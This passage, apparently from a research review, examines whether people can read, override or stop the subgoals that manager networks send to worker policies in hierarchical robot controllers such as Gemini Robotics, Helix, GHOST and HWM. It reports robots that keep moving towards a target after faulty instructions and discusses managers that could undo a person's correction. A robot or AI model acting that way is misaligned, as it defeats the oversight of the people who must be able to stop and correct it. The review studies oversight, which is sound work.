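Suppose the scene alone would send the arm 6 centimetres to the right, and an instruction to go left reduces this to 2 centimetres. With ω = 1, the arm still moves 2 centimetres to the right. With ω = 2, it moves 6 + 2 × (2 − 6) = −2, or 2 centimetres to the left.

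The better of the method's two versions, which used a separately trained model to predict a₀, raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. π0.5 still did the old task more often, at 36.2%. The method can amplify a weak response to the instruction, but it doesn't help if the policy doesn't respond to the instruction at all.

The workers' very different training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-perfect success of Chen and colleagues' operator. Chen and colleagues consider LIBERO too narrow for their method, because its recordings show each task done in much the same way from similar starting positions. Their worker learned from more varied recordings and many descriptions of each movement. π0.7, which came out after π0.5, also had much more varied training. A worker's response to override commands therefore seems to depend heavily on whether its training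 made those commands necessary.

### Failing a task without giving it up

A person may want a robot to stop instead of doing something else. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied a related case by giving eight robot models instructions that made no sense in the scene. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there, and others were physically impossible or self-contradictory. The benchmark contains 1,413 such cases, each with and without an added instruction telling the model to check for problems and hold back if it found any.

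When the instruction made no sense, the models completed the original task less often, by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points. This drop does not necessarily reflect refusal, because a robot can also try to do the task and fail.

To tell the difference, Hou and colleagues paired each faulty instruction with a valid one for the same starting scene. One of their measures compares how far the gripper closed in on its original target in the two runs:

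target approach ratio = A₋ / A₊

The ratio is A₋/A₊, capped at 1, where A₋ is the reduction in distance with the faulty instruction and A₊ is the reduction with the valid one. If the gripper gets 24 centimetres closer with the faulty instruction and 30 centimetres closer with the valid one, the ratio is 0.8. The robot may not complete the task, but it has clearly moved towards the same object.

Hou and colleagues looked only at cases in which the valid run succeeded and the faulty one failed. In the faulty runs, the robots often kept approaching the original target, and their first 20 actions tended to resemble those of the valid run. They call this "Failed Persistence". The added instruction to check for problems didn't reliably help, and with some models it coincided with worse performance on valid tasks.

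A test of a veto has to track the robot's movements as well as whether it completes the forbidden task, because an arm that fails to grasp a glass could still knock it over. The models in this benchmark had to infer from a faulty instruction that they should not act, so the results don't show how they would respond to a plain "stop". The results also don't apply to an emergency switch that cuts power to the motors, since the switch doesn't rely on the worker.

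### Commands that compete with another goal

In the successful trials, the operators wanted the robot to do useful tasks, mostly of a kind it had trained on. They either replaced the manager from the start or filled in while it had no goal of its own. Nobody had to stop a manager that was pursuing a different goal, or keep it from undoing a correction once it regained control. The trials are good evidence that a person can do the manager's job with a cooperative worker, but they provide very little evidence about overruling a manager whose goal conflicts with the person's.

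The design of the goal channel would affect the outcome of such a conflict. Chen and colleagues' worker receives only the current command, so replacing that command removes the manager's instruction completely. π0.7's prompt contains both the overall task and the next step. If the task is "clear the table" and a person changes the next step to "leave the plates where they are", the worker receives both. Its training would have taught it little about which to follow, because the step in its training examples was normally part of the task.

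After a new command, the worker may also have the new written step but an image of the previous one. On most of its robots, π0.7 carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement before it chooses its next actions, and a new set of images takes about 1.25 seconds to arrive. The delay hardly matters when the person is coaching the worker through a recipe, where one step leads to the next. But if the person is trying to keep the gripper away from something, the worker could spend the delay moving towards the scene in the old image.

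Researchers could test an override by giving the manager and the person different goals. The manager might send the arm to a red cup, and the person might step in halfway to send it to a blue one or hold it still. The researchers would need to record whether the person's first command worked, how far the arm travelled towards the red cup afterwards, and where it went once the manager regained control. In some runs, the manager should keep issuing subgoals during the intervention, so that the software has to block them.

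## Readable and unreadable goal interfaces in current robots

People could take the manager's place in those trials because the workers accepted photographs, drawn lines or words. Some other two-level robots from 2025 and 2026 use subgoals that nobody could write by hand. Two-level robots from those years use four kinds of subgoal: images, words, marked points and latent vectors. If a robot has to put a cup on a plate, the first subgoal might be a picture of the gripper holding the cup, the words "pick up the cup", a few points marked on the camera image where the gripper should go, or a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

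The designers' papers and web pages show which kind of goal interface they chose and often why, but not how common each kind is or whether anyone running these robots has used the subgoals for oversight.

### Images

The manager in *Dream What I Can* (2026) takes a camera image and a written instruction, and generates a short series of images of the stages ahead. The worker then tries to reach those stages. Because the images are the only link between manager and worker, the designers can train the manager on video alone, without recorded robot actions, and pair it with any compatible worker.

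Unlike Director's pictures, these pictures are the worker's actual input, so a person who edited one to move the cup would change the command. The worker might still respond to only part of the picture.

Ai and colleagues added images to π0.7's written steps because words leave out details that matter for movement. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. In Liu and colleagues' PILOT, generated images also mean the user doesn't have to supply a goal photograph.

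### Words

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a manager that sends its worker instructions in ordinary language. The manager is a vision-language model that can search the web, and it decides when each step is finished. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it might check the weather forecast and then send "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The worker divides this into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes into single motions, such as "move the gripper to the left".

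The worker writes these smaller steps as text, called a thinking trace, and adds them to its input before it moves. In one run, a humanoid robot was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next trace described picking up the bottle with the left hand.

The researchers argue that people can use the traces to inspect planned actions and predict the robot's next steps. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says in its announcement that the traces make the robot's decisions more transparent. The evidence is a set of examples, not a test with people. In a study by Towers and colleagues, participants felt they understood written descriptions of an agent's next action, but the descriptions barely helped them.

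Written instructions do make failures easier to sort. The researchers compared two managers on long tasks and divided the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | General-purpose manager (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Manager specialised for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Worker couldn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

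Hafner and colleagues hoped that decoded goals would let people audit the manager's decisions. If a manager sends the instruction "pick up the socks" when the task calls for a jacket, anyone can see that the manager made the mistake. Director's goals are decoded into pictures, so investigators would first have to agree on what a picture shows.

In the next version, Google gave the manager some oversight duties. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether the manager refuses unsafe calls to its tools and asks for human help when it is uncertain. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the manager stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. These safeguards rely on the manager's judgement, so they do not replace a person who checks the manager's instructions.

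### Marked points

*GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot arm whose subgoals are gripper positions. The manager predicts where the gripper should be at the end of the current phase, for example when it closes on a mug. Each prediction consists of four points in 3D space: the gripper's base, its two fingertips and the centre of its grasp.

Software projects three of these points onto each camera image and turns each one into a heatmap. The value at pixel x is

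H(x) = √(‖x − p‖ / d)

where p is the projected point and d is the length of the image's diagonal. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the diagonal is 800 pixels. The heatmap is then 0 at the point itself, 0.1 at a distance of 8 pixels and 0.5 at 200 pixels. The square root makes the values change fastest near the target, where precision matters most.

A viewer can lay the heatmap over the camera image to see where the gripper is supposed to go. Krishna and colleagues also draw the weights the manager assigns to many candidate positions before it picks one. Like Beyret and colleagues' map of the tabletop, this drawing shows which other targets the manager rated as likely.

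Only the manager receives the written task. The worker gets the heatmaps, the camera images and readings from the robot's body, so replacing the heatmaps would replace the whole command. To replace them, a person would have to mark points that agree across the camera views. In the published trials, the trained manager always produced the heatmaps.

The marks show where the gripper should go but not what it should do to the object. Krishna and colleagues take most of their training subgoals from moments when the gripper opens or closes, and they warn that this method may not suit continuous actions such as pouring or stirring. A mark beside a jug wouldn't show whether the robot was about to pour from it or move it.

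### Latent vectors

Figure's *Helix* describes a controller for the company's humanoid robots. Its manager, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, condenses the user's command and the camera image into a single latent vector 7 to 9 times a second. A worker with 80 million parameters combines the latest vector with its own view of the scene and updates the robot's movements 200 times a second.

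Figure chose this design mainly for speed. Large vision-language models recognise many objects but are too slow to control fingers, while small policies are fast but recognise far fewer. The vector lets each network run at its own speed.

Figure trains both networks together, so errors in the worker's movements also adjust the manager through the vector it sends the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this in their feudal network because they expected goals trained this way to lose their meaning. The Helix page describes no decoder or other way to check whether that happened in Helix. Even with a decoder, a person couldn't review each vector, because a new one arrives about every eighth of a second.

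People can still set the written command. When told to "pick up the desert item", the robot picked up a toy cactus. The worker also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete. An operator could read this estimate, but couldn't tell from a figure of 60% what the robot will do next.

In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a third network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The worker sends it target joint positions, which an engineer could draw as a pose, as with HIRO's subgoals, but these targets cover only the next few milliseconds. The goals that cover longer stretches, such as those in a four-minute run with a dishwasher, are still latent vectors.

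A latent subgoal can strongly influence the worker without being readable. *DIAL* (2026) makes the manager's predicted future the worker's target, and the worker finds actions that lead there. Two looser designs, which only added predictions to the worker's other inputs, succeeded in 49.6% and 47.2% of trials, worse than the full system. The stricter design should make the worker less likely to stray from its subgoal, but a person still couldn't tell what the subgoal was.

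### A slow planner and a fast planner

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes HWM, a robot controller whose latent subgoals have a clearer meaning. Each one is a prediction of what the robot's image encoder would output for a future camera view. A slow planner acts as the manager and a fast planner as the worker. Both search for good actions with learned world models instead of using a trained policy.

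The person supplies a goal image, along with the position of the gripper in that image. Control then proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current view into a latent state z₁ and the goal image into z_g.
2. The slow planner searches for two "macro-actions", l₁ and l₂. Each is a list of four numbers that summarises a longer stretch of movement. It minimises ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, l₂; z₁)‖₁, where F₂ is the slow world model.
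3. The state that F₂ predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal, z̃₁.
4. The fast planner searches for two ordinary actions, a₁ and a₂, that minimise ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, a₂; z₁)‖₁, where F₁ is the fast world model.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and both planners start again from the new view.

Because the slow planner looks further ahead, it can propose the kind of detour that PILOT's planner missed when its only goal was a photograph of the finished task. The researchers compared HWM with V-JEPA 2-AC, a single-level planner with the same architecture and training data as HWM's fast level. Each had only one goal image:

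| Task | Single-level planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The cup and box results come from 50 trials each, and the drawer results from 35. The gap is too large to be luck. HWM also helped in simulation, raising success on the longest Push-T trips from 17% to 61%.

The 70% is an average over ten arrangements of the cup and its destination, each tried five times. The robot succeeded every time in six arrangements, four times in one, once in another, and never in the other two. A person who repeated the same goal after a failure would therefore usually see it fail again.

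### Pictures that the robot never uses

The paper shows pictures of HWM's subgoals beside the robot's real camera images. The subgoal pictures come from a separate decoder, which the researchers trained to turn the encoder's output back into images. The decoder plays no part in planning or in training the world models, so removing it would not change the robot's behaviour.

Such a decoder can mislead because, like Director's, it was trained on real scenes, and a predicted subgoal may match none of them. If a predicted state falls between "holding the cup" and "just beside the cup", the decoder might produce a clear image of either one, even though the planner predicted neither.

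The picture can also omit information that affects the planner. HWM's robot-arm encoder describes each image patch with 1,408 numbers. Unlike Director's world model, it wasn't trained to reconstruct images, so some of the information in those numbers may have no visible counterpart.

Small errors are another problem. Many of HWM's failures came from misjudged depth or near misses. A subgoal image that places the gripper a centimetre too far from the camera could look convincing and still make the robot miss the cup.

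A sharper picture does not mean a better subgoal, so choosing the design with the clearest pictures could produce a worse robot. When the researchers allowed fewer numbers per macro-action, the pictures became blurrier but often still showed contact and the direction of movement. Allowing more numbers made the predictions more accurate but the subgoals harder for the fast planner to reach. Four numbers worked best on the robot arm.

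One partial check would be to feed the picture back into the encoder. If D is the decoder and E the encoder, a viewer could compare

‖E(D(z̃₁)) − z̃₁‖₁ with ‖z₁ − z̃₁‖₁

The first distance is between the picture and the subgoal, and the second is between the robot's current state and the subgoal. If the first is larger, the picture is a poor guide to the change the robot is trying to make. A small first distance would be reassuring but wouldn't show that the robot can reach the subgoal.

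For the maze experiments, the researchers trained a small network to read the agent's x and y coordinates from the latent state, and drew the plan as a path. This display is easier to check than a picture because someone can measure the error in the coordinates, but it shows only position.

### What a person can still set in HWM

People have more control over HWM's manager than over Director's because they choose the goal image. HWM's slow planner minimises the distance to that image, whereas Director's manager learned its preferences in training. The person therefore knows HWM's objective, at least as a formula, but may not know which features of the image, such as the position of the cup or the arm, count most towards the distance.

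A person can also supply a subgoal. The researchers gave the single-level planner an image of the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object, to pursue before the final goal image. The planner's success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. HWM also reached 80% for both with these images, compared with 70% for the cup and 60% for the box with its own subgoals. Octo reached only 20% for the cup and 10% for the box with the same images.

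HWM's subgoals are easier for a person to set than to read. The encoder turns any photograph into a latent state in one step, without the history that Director's world model requires. Reading a subgoal requires a decoder and some trust that its images are accurate. To override HWM's subgoals, the person would have to keep their image in place, because HWM picks a new subgoal after every action.

### Whether readable goals cost performance

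A readable format could hurt performance by leaving out information the worker needs, or by taking too long to produce. In Director, the compact code improved both the agent's scores and the pictures, so readability and performance don't always conflict. But that comparison was between two kinds of latent subgoal.

Krishna and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They gave the same manager architecture two kinds of output: their own marked points, and a latent summary of a movement borrowed from MimicPlay, an earlier system. They also tested a single-level policy. These are the results when their own system trained only on robot data, with 30 trials for each figure:

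| Task | Single-level | Latent subgoals | Marked points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on a table | 80.0% | 65.0% | 83.3% |
| Fold a baby's onesie | 10.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Hammer a chosen pin | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The readable subgoals did better on every task, though the difference in hammering is only five trials. The folding result is stronger evidence, but it covers only one latent format. A latent subgoal that specified the gripper's position precisely might do as well as a readable one.

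Success also depended heavily on the accuracy of the subgoals. When Krishna and colleagues trained the manager on robot demonstrations of towel folding instead of videos of people, success rose from 40% to 90%. The worker was the same in both cases and had never practised with towels.

The comparison of written goals with latent subgoals is much less controlled. On the same cup and box tasks as HWM, a version of π0.5 that takes written goals succeeded in 68% and 36% of trials, but it had an extra wrist camera and about 77 times as much training data as HWM. Its success also depended on which words were used, even though a person could read all the instructions. The model failed with "platform", "table" and "shelf", and worked only when the researchers put a plate at the destination and asked for the cup to go there.

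Putting readable text inside the worker can also help. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the robot made more progress on multi-step tasks when it wrote a thinking trace before moving. The paper suggests that translating a complex task into short steps and then into movements is easier than translating it all at once.

*CoT-WAM* (2026) offers a compromise, in which the subgoal is a latent vector but training ties it to images of the desired result. Removing the component that handles these visual goals lowered success by 1.2 percentage points on LIBERO and by 4.95 points on LIBERO-Plus, a more varied set of tasks. Here too, a step towards readability seems to have helped, though these scores don't measure how accurately the images represent what the worker will do.

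The case for latent subgoals rests largely on speed and convenience. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* that generating images takes a lot of computation and puts the goals in a different format from the world model's predictions. Their system, LAGO, turns a sentence into five latent subgoals spread along the route. It takes 11 milliseconds per observation, compared with 451 milliseconds for a large model that judges progress from images and text.

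Barbeau and colleagues also replaced LAGO's subgoals with encoded images of points on the true shortest path. Success was about the same in two environments. In the third, a grid with water hazards, the true waypoints improved success on longer routes. So LAGO lost little on the easier problems by predicting latent states instead of using perfect images, but the quality of its predictions limited it on the harder ones.

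Latent subgoals can improve without becoming more readable. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replaced HWM's slow search with a small network that guides the same world model. They trained the network to make the predicted states match recorded ones. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated benchmarks and stayed level on a fourth, and the system ran 1.28 to 4.39 times as fast. But the new manager no longer compares thousands of candidate plans, so an investigator would lose a possible record of the plans it rejected.

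These comparisons give little sign that readable subgoals make robots less successful, though few of them change only the subgoal format. The delay from readable subgoals is clearer, since Helix's manager updates its vector about ten times in the time π0.7's image model takes to generate one set of images. That delay matters less for a manager that changes its instruction every few seconds, which also gives a person time to read it.
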